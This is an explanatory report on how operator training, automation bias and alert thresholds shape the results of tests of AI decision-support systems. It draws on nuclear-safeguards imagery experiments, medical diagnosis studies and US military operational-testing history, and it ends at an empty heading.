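# Operator Training and Human-Machine Teaming in Tests of AI Decision-Support Systems

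## Why the same algorithm performs differently with different operators

An AI decision-support system is software that provides advice, a ranking, an alert or a set of options, and leaves the decision to a person, called the operator. Radiologists use such systems to look for tumours on scans, and armed forces use them to find objects in imagery. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) traces them from 1970s programs that collated information for staff work, through designs of the 2000s that recommended a decision, to today's machine-learning systems. The operator and the system performing the task together are called a human-machine team.

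An analyst who works on nuclear safeguards might search photographs for hyperboloid cooling towers, the tall, narrow-waisted kind that stand beside many power reactors. Safeguards are the international checks against states diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. An algorithm first draws a box around anything in each photograph that it classifies as a cooling tower, and the analyst then decides whether the photograph shows one. The algorithm sometimes boxes a smokestack, which is a false alarm, or fails to box a tower, which is a miss.

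In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues turned this task into an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They simulated the algorithm so that they could fix its accuracy at 80% and choose where it went wrong. Correct output helped both online workers with no particular background and nuclear fuel cycle experts. When the output was wrong, the online workers did worse than they had with no boxes, while the experts did no worse. The expert group was small, and the comparison is only a case study. Still, the software was identical for both groups, so a measure of how well "the system" performs on this task would have differed between them.

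### Three measurements

A tester can measure the algorithm alone, the person alone, or the two together. A standalone test compares the algorithm's boxes with the known positions of the towers. A test of the unaided person scores the analyst on the same photographs without boxes. A team test scores the decisions that operators make with the system's help. An operational test adds realistic conditions and typical users, meaning operators whose skill and training match those of the people who will use the system in service.

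The team's result doesn't follow from the separate results of the algorithm and the operator. In a simpler version of the Sandia task, people searched cloudy grey images for a letter T among near-identical shapes, and got 79% right unaided. Adding boxes from a simulated algorithm raised their accuracy even when the algorithm was right only half the time. A tester who saw only the algorithm's standalone score would have rejected it, even though it helped people who were far more accurate than it was.

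In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee advising the US Air Force warns that a team may also perform worse than its human members would without the AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together on 3,957 questions about matters such as unsafe plans and deceptive AI behaviour. Groups of three unaided people, voting, got 62.5% right, and the AI model Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. The people and the model made different mistakes, and one or the other was right on 78.0% of the questions, which suggests that a good team could do much better than either alone. But when the groups saw the model's three most likely answers, they got 61.7% right. In a study of court-document review, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), assisted reviewers generally did better than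 both unassisted reviewers and the AI alone.

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), a briefing for the Pentagon's testing office, states that nobody can predict team performance from knowledge of the individual members. This is right if a tester has only one score for the machine and one for the person, but slightly too strong if the tester also knows how the operator responds to right and wrong advice. The tester can then calculate the team's accuracy, as a later part of this section shows, but can learn how the operator responds only by watching people use the system.

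### What studies call training

Studies often report that one group of operators had training and another did not. But "training" can mean at least four different things, which may not have the same effect.

Domain expertise is skill at the task itself, without the system, such as the safeguards analyst's ability to tell a cooling tower from a smokestack in a hazy photograph. Tool training is instruction and practice with the particular system, including its known errors. The analyst might learn what the box means and that this model tends to miss towers half hidden by trees. AI literacy training covers how AI systems in general work and fail. It teaches an analyst that image classifiers can be confidently wrong, but not where this one goes wrong. Operators also gain experience of the system's errors by using it. An analyst who watched the model miss an obvious tower last week will probably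 search the next unboxed picture harder, whether or not they have taken a course.

The Sandia experts knew the domain, but nothing suggests they had more practice with the boxes than the online workers did, so their resistance to wrong advice is little evidence of what tool training would do. Nor does domain expertise guarantee good use of a tool. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered questions with AI help, a team's skill at answering did not predict its skill at using the AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice, and a weak one accepted too much that was bad.

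These distinctions are hard to recover from the research literature. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and classed the participants in 20 of them as novices. They classed the participants in the other two as "Domain/AI Users", a category that combines people who know the job with people who know the technology.

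Military practice blurs the same distinctions. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System with technology companies and matched the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly two thousand fewer soldiers. The corps's soldiers had helped to shape the tool over a series of exercises, which gave them extensive, if informal, training on it and long experience with its errors. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) has since named Maven a program of record, meaning a permanent, budgeted acquisition. In DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a member of another formation, V Corps, explains that the aim is "not to make every Soldier an AI expert". That aim is reasonable, but it concerns AI literacy and leaves open how much practice with Maven and its mistakes a new unit needs before it can expect results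 like the 18th Airborne Corps's.

### Automation bias and under-reliance

Operators can go wrong with advice in two directions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, including when it is wrong. Cohen and colleagues give the best-known military case: US crews failed to veto engagements that the Patriot missile system had started automatically, and British and American pilots died. (The shootings took place in 2003, not in 2004 as the paper has it.)

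Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, where the operator acts on a wrong alert, and errors of omission, where the operator fails to act because the system wrongly gave no warning. In the cooling tower task, an operator commits the first error by accepting a smokestack that the algorithm boxed, and the second by passing over a tower that it left unboxed. Gastelum and colleagues found omissions much harder to prevent. An operator can check a box at a glance, but has to search the whole image to find unboxed towers, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Participants often failed to find more than half of the targets that the algorithm had missed.

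In the same experiments, as the simulated algorithm became more accurate, people answered faster and caught a smaller share of its remaining errors. Their overall accuracy still rose, because there were fewer errors to catch. But an operator's vigilance depends partly on the algorithm, so a tester who measures vigilance with one version of the software cannot assume it will be the same with a better one.

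People do not always give in to automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied workers on a child-welfare hotline during a period when the software sometimes displayed miscalculated risk scores. The workers' decisions tracked the correct score more closely than the displayed one, apparently because they were also drawing on the call and on administrative records.

Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* treats it as the usual response to imperfect aids, whose advice people tend to disregard even when it might help. Under-reliance can do as much harm as automation bias but is less well known, perhaps because news reports rarely present an ignored correct warning as a story about software.

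Telling operators to trust the system less is a flawed remedy for automation bias, because a general drop in trust lowers their acceptance of both right and wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people actually do, and reserve "appropriate reliance" for accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The overall rate of reliance is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a yes-or-no task in which the AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases. The team scores 100% if people override the AI exactly where it is wrong, but 33.3% if all their overrides fall on correct advice.

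### A formula for team accuracy

Five quantities are enough to work out how often a team is right. Let p be the algorithm's accuracy, which is what a standalone test produces. Let a be the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and b the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. An operator who rejects advice sets it aside and settles the case alone. Let h1 be the operator's accuracy after rejecting right advice, and h0 the operator's accuracy after rejecting wrong advice. Then:

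team accuracy = p[a + (1 − a)h1] + (1 − p)(1 − b)h0

The advice is right in a share p of cases. The operator accepts it with frequency a and gets the case right; otherwise the operator works alone and gets it right with frequency h1. The advice is wrong in the remaining 1 − p of cases. The operator accepts it with frequency b, which always produces an error, and otherwise rejects it and gets the case right with frequency h0.

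The model is crude, but researchers use its basic structure. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) also assumes an operator who either accepts a recommendation or solves the task alone. It accounts for the effort of checking and finds that the most accurate AI may not give the best team. If the task is yes-or-no and rejecting advice means giving the opposite answer, h1 is 0 and h0 is 1, so only a and b can vary between operators.

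Now take an algorithm that is right 85% of the time and give it to three operators. All the figures are invented.

| Operator | a | b | h1 | h0 | Points earned where advice is right | Points earned where advice is wrong | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trusting | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 82.88 | 0.45 | 83.3% |
| Well-trained | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 83.98 | 6.30 | 90.3% |
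| Distrustful | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 71.40 | 6.30 | 77.7% |

The over-trusting operator trails the well-trained one by about 7 points, and nearly 6 of those come from the cases where the advice is wrong. In those cases, the over-trusting operator accepts the advice more often and is worse at solving the case alone. If this operator learned to reject wrong advice as often as the well-trained one (b falls from 0.90 to 0.40) but got no better at solving those cases, the last term would rise from 0.45 to 2.70 points. If they instead became as good at solving the cases (h0 rises from 0.3 to 0.7) but still accepted 90% of wrong advice, it would rise only to 1.05. Expertise therefore adds little when the operator accepts most wrong advice, and rejecting wrong advice helps much less without expertise. Which of the four kinds of training a study gave its participants matters because domain expertise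 should act mainly on h1 and h0, and the other three mainly on a and b.

The distrustful operator scores the same as the well-trained one when the advice is wrong. The 12.6-point gap between them lies entirely in the first term, and because h1 is the same for both, it comes from the difference in a. The distrustful operator rejects 40% of the good advice and then gets 40% of those cases wrong.

Two of the three teams do worse than the algorithm would alone. A team beats its algorithm only if the operator corrects more errors than they introduce by overriding correct answers, that is, if (1 − p)(1 − b)h0 is larger than p(1 − a)(1 − h1). The well-trained operator corrects 6.3 errors per hundred cases and introduces 1.0. The distrustful operator also corrects 6.3 but introduces 13.6.

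A better algorithm does not remove the problem. If p rises ten points to 0.95 and nothing else changes, the distrustful team's accuracy rises only about four points, from 77.7% to 81.9%. The well-trained team reaches 96.0%, one point above the algorithm. But holding everything else constant is optimistic, because people at Sandia caught fewer errors as the algorithm improved. If the well-trained operator's b rose from 0.40 to 0.70, the team would score 94.9%, slightly below the algorithm alone.

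Both halves of the formula appear, at least roughly, in real data. Shi and colleagues report human accuracy separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. When people could see Sonnet's candidate answers, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% where it was wrong. Weighted by how often Sonnet was right or wrong, these changes amount to a gain of 4.8 points and a loss of 5.6, so overall accuracy fell by less than one point despite a large shift in behaviour. The fit is approximate because the researchers scored people against the model's standalone answers, not the advice each person saw. They also do not treat the comparison as proof that the help caused the change.

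*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping group, did not find the same damage. Participants saw two candidate answers on questions where the AI was least confident. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was not. The help did not make people reliably better at catching the AI's mistakes in either study.

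To measure a and b, researchers usually record the operator's first answer, show the advice, and record the final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that cases where the operator and the AI agreed from the start don't show whether the operator relied on the AI. Researchers therefore count only the disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates acceptance this way when first answers exist, and otherwise estimates it by comparison with a group that had no AI. These acceptance rates can't be used directly as a and b in the formula, because a and b cover every case. If an operator already agrees with 80% of the right advice and switches to the AI's answer for half of the rest, the published acceptance rate is 50% but a is 90%.

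Another problem is that wrong advice is rare. An algorithm that is right 95% of the time gives wrong advice in about five of every hundred cases, which is far too few to estimate b. Testers can get round this with seeded errors, which are pieces of wrong advice inserted on purpose to see whether operators catch them. Gastelum and colleagues planted every mistake in their study, which is why they could say so much about how people responded to mistakes.

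### Why the best alert threshold depends on the operator

An alerting system makes two kinds of error, misses and false alarms, so the single accuracy figure used so far doesn't fully describe the algorithm. Whoever configures the system chooses the balance between the two errors.

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, is a mathematical account of how a detector decides whether a target is present. Each picture gives the detector some amount of evidence for a target. Pictures with targets give more evidence on average, but the bell curves for pictures with and without targets overlap. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, written d′. The detector raises an alert when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms but does not change d′. The best threshold depends on how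 common targets are and how serious each kind of error is. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two jointly.

An operator using an alerting system is also a detector, with their own evidence, and should use one cutoff when the system alerts and another when it doesn't. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work out a case in which the person and the aid are equally sensitive (d′ = 1 for both) and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. On an evidence scale where zero is midway between the means for targets and non-targets, the unaided person should say "target" above −0.69. With the aid, the cutoff should drop to −1.32 after an alert and rise to 0.31 without one. An operator who keeps the two cutoffs too close together is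 under-relying on the aid, and if the cutoffs are equal, performs as if it were switched off. As the cutoffs move too far apart, the operator's performance approaches that of the aid alone.

Even perfect use of the aid brings modest gains. In this example, the best possible combined sensitivity is about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is 2 and the person's is 1, the combination reaches only about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing and can easily make the result worse. Meyer and Kuchar also reviewed earlier experiments and found that people tended to give too little weight to valid aids and too much to worthless ones.

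The two cutoffs depend on the aid's own threshold, because the threshold determines what an alert means. With a strict threshold, an alert is strong evidence and silence is weak evidence, while a loose threshold reverses this. The threshold and the cutoffs therefore need to be chosen together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarms of flight decks and power plants as one detector and the human monitor as another, each receiving partly overlapping, noisy information. Designers usually set an alarm to give the best detection and false alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the alarm and the person together, and that the joint result is highly sensitive to how the person monitors.

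In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 100 contain a tower. On a strict setting, the algorithm misses 20 towers and raises 20 false alarms. On a loose setting, it misses 5 and raises 100 false alarms. An analyst then reviews the photographs, keeping every correct detection and finding a fifth of the towers the algorithm missed. A careful analyst also dismisses 90% of the false alarms, while a credulous one dismisses half.

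| Total errors in 1,000 photographs | Algorithm alone | With a careful analyst | With a credulous analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 40 | 18 | 26 |
| Loose threshold | 105 | 14 | 54 |

The best threshold depends on the analyst as well as the algorithm. The strict setting scores far higher when the algorithm is tested alone, and the credulous analyst needs it too. The careful analyst does better with the loose setting, because false boxes are easy to dismiss but towers without boxes are hard to find.

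Veit, Wilber and colleagues (2015), in *On Optimizing Human-Machine Task Assignments*, observed the effect with a real detector that looked for cars in photographs while paid workers removed its false detections. The threshold that was best for the machine alone was no longer best once workers had time to check its output. With more checking time, a setting that made the machine itself less accurate gave better combined results. Gastelum and colleagues reach the same practical conclusion for safeguards work and recommend a lower threshold.

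That advice has a limit, because people who hear too many false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. An analyst who starts dismissing boxes without checking them will dismiss real towers along with the smokestacks. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, interpret Sorkin and Woods as showing that an alarm improves a person's performance only when false alarms are relatively rare. Their own experiments, published in 2007, suggest otherwise. Student pilots flew a tracking task while an imperfect alert warned them of approaching aircraft. When the researchers changed the alert from equal numbers of misses and false alarms to four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied with it less but judged conflicts more accurately and flew better, presumably because they could ignore the traffic display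 while the alert was silent. Neither finding seems safe to generalise, since the harm from false alarms depends on how quickly a particular operator, with a particular workload, can check them.

### Three views on testing

Testers disagree about how to handle differences between operators. Some would score the algorithm alone, arguing that a standalone result is repeatable and that differences between people only blur it. Others would test with typical users, since their decisions will count in service. Still others would deliberately vary operators' training within the test to measure how much the result depends on it. Much of the disagreement is over empirical questions: how much results vary between operators, whether training changes which advice people accept or only how confident they feel about it, and whether results hold in service as the software changes and operators grow used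 to it. The answers determine what assurance claim a tester can justify, meaning an evidence-backed statement that the system will perform acceptably under stated conditions, and whether those conditions must specify who operates the system.

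## The case for testing the algorithm without the operator

One practical reason to leave the operator out is that testing the algorithm alone is faster and less expensive. Once a tester has a set of photographs or medical cases with known answers, running an algorithm on them takes little more than computing time. The tester can use thousands of cases and rerun them all whenever the developer updates the software. An analyst who has already searched a photograph for cooling towers can't search it again as if for the first time, so testing each new version with operators requires new photographs or new analysts.

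The number of cases matters because small tests are noisy. If an algorithm is right 85% of the time, a test on 300 cases measures its accuracy to within about four percentage points (at 95% confidence), and a test on 5,000 cases to within about one. The larger test would detect an update that adds two points of accuracy, but the smaller one could easily miss it. Testing the algorithm with operators adds more noise, because operators differ from each other and from one day to the next.

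*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 off-the-shelf language models on one benchmark of 304 hard medical cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 49.3% right, and its o3 model got 78.6%. Testing how well doctors worked with each model would have required a new group of doctors every time.

A standalone test also keeps the operator's mistakes and corrections out of the algorithm's score. If a team's accuracy drops after an update, a tester who has only the team score can't tell whether the new software is worse or the new shift of analysts is less careful. A buyer comparing two products has the same problem if different analysts try each one, because the scores partly reflect differences between the analysts.

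### When the person lowers the result

The more serious argument for testing the algorithm without the operator is that the operator often makes the result worse. Convenience alone would be a poor reason to leave out an operator who improves it.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine studies with different scoring systems, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

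The average combines gains and losses. Where people outperformed the AI, the team did better than either alone, with a gain of 0.46, but where the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in decision support. Teams showed a loss of 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, and a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance, on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

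So a tester who expects the algorithm to be better than its operators has some reason to think the operators will reduce accuracy. The size of the loss is hard to predict for any particular system, because nearly all of the variation between the pooled results reflects real differences between experiments. The comparison also slightly understates how well teams do, because it measures them against the better of the human and AI scores. When those scores are close, luck helps to decide which is higher, and this slightly inflates the score that teams have to beat.

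Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the type of participant made no significant difference to the team's result. This is weak support for leaving operators out of tests, because the experiments they compared also differed in task and software, and the comparison doesn't test what happens when the same people receive more training.

The experiments also end in mid-2023, before today's leading models existed. If AI now outscores people on many more tasks, more tasks should fall into the group where teams lost accuracy. That is an extrapolation, though, and some newer studies did not measure the team's performance.

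### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The most prominent recent medical result comes from a standalone test. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a medical case step by step. Nori and colleagues had described its design in a preprint the year before. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one who argues against the leading diagnosis, and one who vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.

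The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The diagnostician, human or AI, can ask questions, order tests, or give a diagnosis, which is final. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and provides a finding only when the diagnostician requests it. If the diagnostician orders a test missing from the published case, the gatekeeper invents a result consistent with the rest, because replying "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. A third model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis.

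EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. Microsoft tested generalists working individually, not specialist teams.

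Microsoft reported scores for MAI-DxO and for physicians working without it, but none for physicians working with it. The study is strong evidence that the system can diagnose difficult simulated cases far better than a generalist can, but it does not show what a generalist would do with the system's advice.

The difference could be large. Suppose physicians couldn't tell when MAI-DxO was wrong, and matched the 36% average for physicians in the complex cases where they overruled it. The pair would score about 60% if they overruled it in half of the cases, and about 78% if they did so in one case in ten. If they somehow overruled it only where it was wrong, they would score above 83%. The published results don't rule out any of these outcomes.

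The doctors' scores also depended on the test conditions. Physicians scored 14 points higher when they could use textbooks and online references. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that in the 2025 version of the study, the 21 doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI, and scored about 20%. A claim that software beats doctors has to specify which doctors were tested and what resources they could use.

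Microsoft's next step is a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study replaces simulated cases with real patients, but as EconoTimes describes the plan, it still tests the physician and the system separately.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a smaller study, includes the missing arm. It tested four models on 40 rare diseases and picked one to represent them. Then 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same cases unaided, and again after seeing that model's main diagnosis and five alternatives, with a warning that the suggestions might be wrong. The study therefore measured the model alone, the physicians alone, and the physicians with the model. However, the physicians did both rounds on the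 same day, so any improvement could come partly from seeing the cases a second time.

### Why a team needs two baselines

With all three measurements, a tester can make two comparisons, and the answers may conflict. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans*, define them as average gains. If T is the team's result on a task, Y<sub>H</sub> the result the person would have got alone and Y<sub>A</sub> the result the AI would have got alone, then:

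gain over the person = average of (T − Y<sub>H</sub>)

gain over the AI = average of (T − Y<sub>A</sub>)

If accuracy is the only concern, an organisation that can use the person, the AI or both should keep the team only if it is more accurate than the person alone and more accurate than the AI alone. Comparing the team only with the person can show that the AI helps, but not whether the person adds anything to the AI.

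Khosravi and Huo applied this to existing data in which doctors had judged possible melanomas with and without AI support. The data contained 1,508 reads, each being one doctor's judgement of one case. Each read scored 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A doctor who puts the probability of melanoma at 80% scores 0.96 if it is melanoma and 0.36 if it isn't.

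With AI support, the doctors scored 0.084 higher than they had alone, a clear improvement, but 0.021 lower than the AI alone. The second difference is borderline (standard error 0.011) and might be due to chance. When the AI also gave explanations, the gain over unaided doctors was slightly smaller (0.071), and the shortfall against the AI was larger and clearer (0.033).

In four further comparisons, all from chest X-ray reading, assisted clinicians again scored higher than unaided clinicians and lower than the AI, so the team did not beat both baselines in any of the six settings. The scoring rule may favour the software somewhat, because it penalises people who judge cases well but are bad at stating probabilities. These were also reader studies, in which nobody was treating a patient based on the answers.

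Teams do not always do worse than the software alone. Khosravi and Huo also cite a coding benchmark, built for collaboration, on which the AI agent alone solved 0.67% of tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%. This fits the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found, since the people were much better than the AI on this benchmark.

The right baseline depends on what the organisation is allowed to do. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the AI alone is not an option, and the organisation should decide whether to buy the system by comparing doctors who use it with unaided doctors. Comparing doctors who use it with the AI alone measures how much accuracy is lost by requiring a doctor, which is worth knowing even if nobody intends to drop the requirement.

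### What a standalone score can predict

The best argument for testing the algorithm without operators is that people can lower the result, but that finding comes entirely from tests that included them. Without tests of the AI-assisted doctors, nobody would know that their melanoma judgements fell short of the AI's, or by how much.

If operators reduce accuracy, an organisation might remove them, retrain them, or limit which cases they can change. If it does none of these, the operators will go on reducing accuracy in service, and the standalone score will overstate the accuracy the organisation gets. The advocates' argument can therefore support deploying a system without an operator, but it doesn't support testing it without one if it will be deployed with one.

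An algorithm's standalone score is enough to predict results in service when no operator makes the decision. It is also enough when the tester already knows how often operators accept right and wrong advice and how well they do when they reject it, because the tester can then put the score into the formula for team accuracy.

Testers are rarely in the first situation, and they can't safely borrow the missing numbers from another task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for different jobs. Two of them came out like this:

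| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Two AI systems with the same standalone score had team results 21 points apart. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI on it. That is plausible, but people who know birds would also do better on the cases where they set the advice aside, and the total scores can't separate the two effects. Either way, the outcome depended on how good the operators were at the job, which a standalone test doesn't measure.

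The reanalysed clinical data support the same conclusion. On melanoma, the AI's lead over unaided doctors was about 0.104, and doctors assisted by the AI closed 0.084 of that gap, or about 80%. On chest X-rays, assisted clinicians closed between about 14% and 43% of the gap, although some of those gains are too small to measure well. A hospital that knew only the size of the AI's lead over its staff could not have worked out how much of the gap they would close by using the software.

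The case for testing the algorithm alone is much stronger where no operator makes the decision. If software sorts images and nobody reviews the result, its standalone accuracy on realistic cases is what matters. But other people are still involved. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, criticises multiple-choice tests of medical AI because "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." MAI-DxO's test improves on those because the system has to ask for its information. Still, the gatekeeper that answers its questions uses tidy clinical language, which a frightened patient may not do.

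### Standalone testing as a first stage

Even so, standalone tests seem necessary as the first stage of a larger test. Putting people in front of unchecked software would be wasteful and sometimes dangerous. A large standalone test also shows where the algorithm's errors are concentrated, so the tester can choose realistic errors to seed in the team test. Rerunning it after each update is a quick way to find out whether the software has got worse.

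Medical commentators already treat standalone results roughly like this. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians. It advises clinicians that such models may now give high-quality second opinions, but should only supplement the doctor's judgement until researchers have tested them prospectively, on new patients as they arrive.

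Requiring the algorithm to match its operators would set the pass mark for the first stage too high. It would rule out both the coding agent that solved fewer than one task in a hundred on its own and the inaccurate but useful aid in the Sandia letter search. A low standalone score is a good reason to reject software that will work unsupervised, but a much weaker reason to reject software that will advise a competent person.

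The cost argument also changes once a system is in service. The organisation then sees the team's results routinely, but has to pay to find out what the person or the AI would have done alone. Rerunning the AI is usually cheap, but asking an expert to redo a case without help is not. Khosravi and Huo propose a rule for spending a limited budget on such replays. Other things being equal, the chance of replaying a case is proportional to √(s/c)/d, where s measures how hard the missing result is to predict, c is the cost of obtaining it, and d is how far the team's gain over the person or AI alone is from the minimum the organisation requires. Replays are therefore more likely when the gain is close to that minimum.

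In simulations where the team beat both baselines and one comparison was much closer than the other, the rule established that the team was better 77% of the time, against 65% for a standard method at the same cost. When the two comparisons were equally close, the rule did worse than the standard method, 39% against 44%. The saving is modest and depends on one comparison being closer than the other, but it weakens the claim that measuring people is too expensive. A tester can ask experts to repeat a well-chosen sample of cases and have the software rerun the rest.

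## The case for testing with typical users

If a person will make the decisions in service, the tester has to choose who makes them in the test. The company that built the cooling tower software could supply its own analysts, who have seen thousands of its boxes and know where it goes wrong. But the safeguards agency that buys the software will give it to inspectors who have taken a short course. People who favour typical users would run the test with inspectors who have taken the same course, because the agency will depend on their decisions.

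In the invented example of team accuracy, the same algorithm scored 90.3% with the well-trained operator and 83.3% with the over-trusting one. If the company tested with well-trained operators and the agency employed over-trusting ones, the agency's accuracy would be seven percentage points lower than in the test.

A real workforce contains several kinds of operator. Suppose that half the inspectors are over-trusting, 30% are distrustful (scoring 77.7%) and 20% are well-trained. Their average score is 83.0%, but a tester who recruited only one kind could report anything from 78% to 90%. Testing with typical users therefore means recruiting a sample that reflects the mix of operators in the workforce. The sample also has to match the workforce in domain expertise, tool training, AI literacy and experience of the system's errors, and matching job titles covers only domain expertise, at best.

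### Golden crews

The rule of testing with typical users grew out of military experience with unrepresentative crews. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, repeatedly criticised weapons tests in the 1970s and 1980s. GAO's *Operational Test and Evaluation Can Contribute More to Decisionmaking* (1986) counted 32 past cases of unrealistic testing, in which the people, equipment or surroundings differed from those in service.

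Two years later, GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988) examined the tests of six major weapon systems. The operators were not typical in four of the six, in most cases because they came from an unusually skilled or experienced pool. GAO called them "golden crews". Support staff were not all typical in four of the five tests where the question applied, mostly because contractors did maintenance that soldiers would have to do in the field. In the test of the Army's Aquila drone, a contractor's technician entered the crew area uninvited during a mission and advised the crew.

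GAO concluded that the tests tended to make weapons look more effective than they would be in combat. The crews were only part of the reason, since the tests also used easy targets, weak opposing forces and familiar terrain. The report therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to the crews.

The Army Helicopter Improvement Program, one of the six cases, comes closer. It mounted a sight above a scout helicopter's rotor so that the crew could search for targets while the helicopter hid behind a hill. The equipment predates modern AI, but its operators similarly had to interpret the output of an imperfect sensor. In 1987 the Army compared the helicopter with several alternatives, having formed the test unit a year earlier so that it could train. The new helicopter's crews included two instructor pilots, while the crews of its closest rival, the Apache, had none.

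Even so, the crews struggled to find targets with the thermal imager, which shows differences in heat. About three weeks into the scored trials, the manufacturer taught them a class on tuning it. In the first trial afterwards, a crew whose previous best was two groups of targets found all five. One trial isn't enough to measure the improvement, but the crews confirmed in interviews that their original training had been wrong. The Apache crews had also complained about their imager training but got no class, so the comparison now favoured the new helicopter for a reason unrelated to its design.

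Army analysts found that the class had only a small effect. GAO attributed this result to their method. They split the trials into nine groups and compared them in pairs, instead of comparing all the trials before the class with all those after it. They also required 95% confidence, although they used 80% elsewhere in the same report. With so few trials in each group, only a very large difference would have counted as significant.

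### The legal definition

Auditors applied the typical-user principle before Congress wrote the phrase "typical military users" into the law on operational testing. GAO's *Operational Testing of Air Force Systems Requires Several Improvements* (1978) describes an operational test as one in which the people who operate, maintain and support a system have similar qualifications to those who will do so in the field. In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the Pentagon. GAO later explained that Congress was responding to reports that officials who bought weapons had conflicts of interest in overseeing the tests, and that new systems performed poorly in service.

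The law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 139*, defines operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". This wording describes who will eventually use the equipment but leaves open who should operate it during the test, so a tester could in principle use experts and then estimate how ordinary soldiers would do.

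The Department of Defense's *DOD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines operational testing as testing under realistic combat conditions "using typical military users". It also restricts the contractor's staff to the role they will have in service, so they may maintain the system during the test only if they will maintain it on deployment.

However, the instruction does not define "typical". GAO had the same difficulty in 1988 and borrowed a definition from the testing director's testimony to Congress, under which test participants should represent the people who will use the system once it is fielded. This definition is sensible, but it requires a forecast of who those users will be.

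### What the Pentagon asks of AI testers

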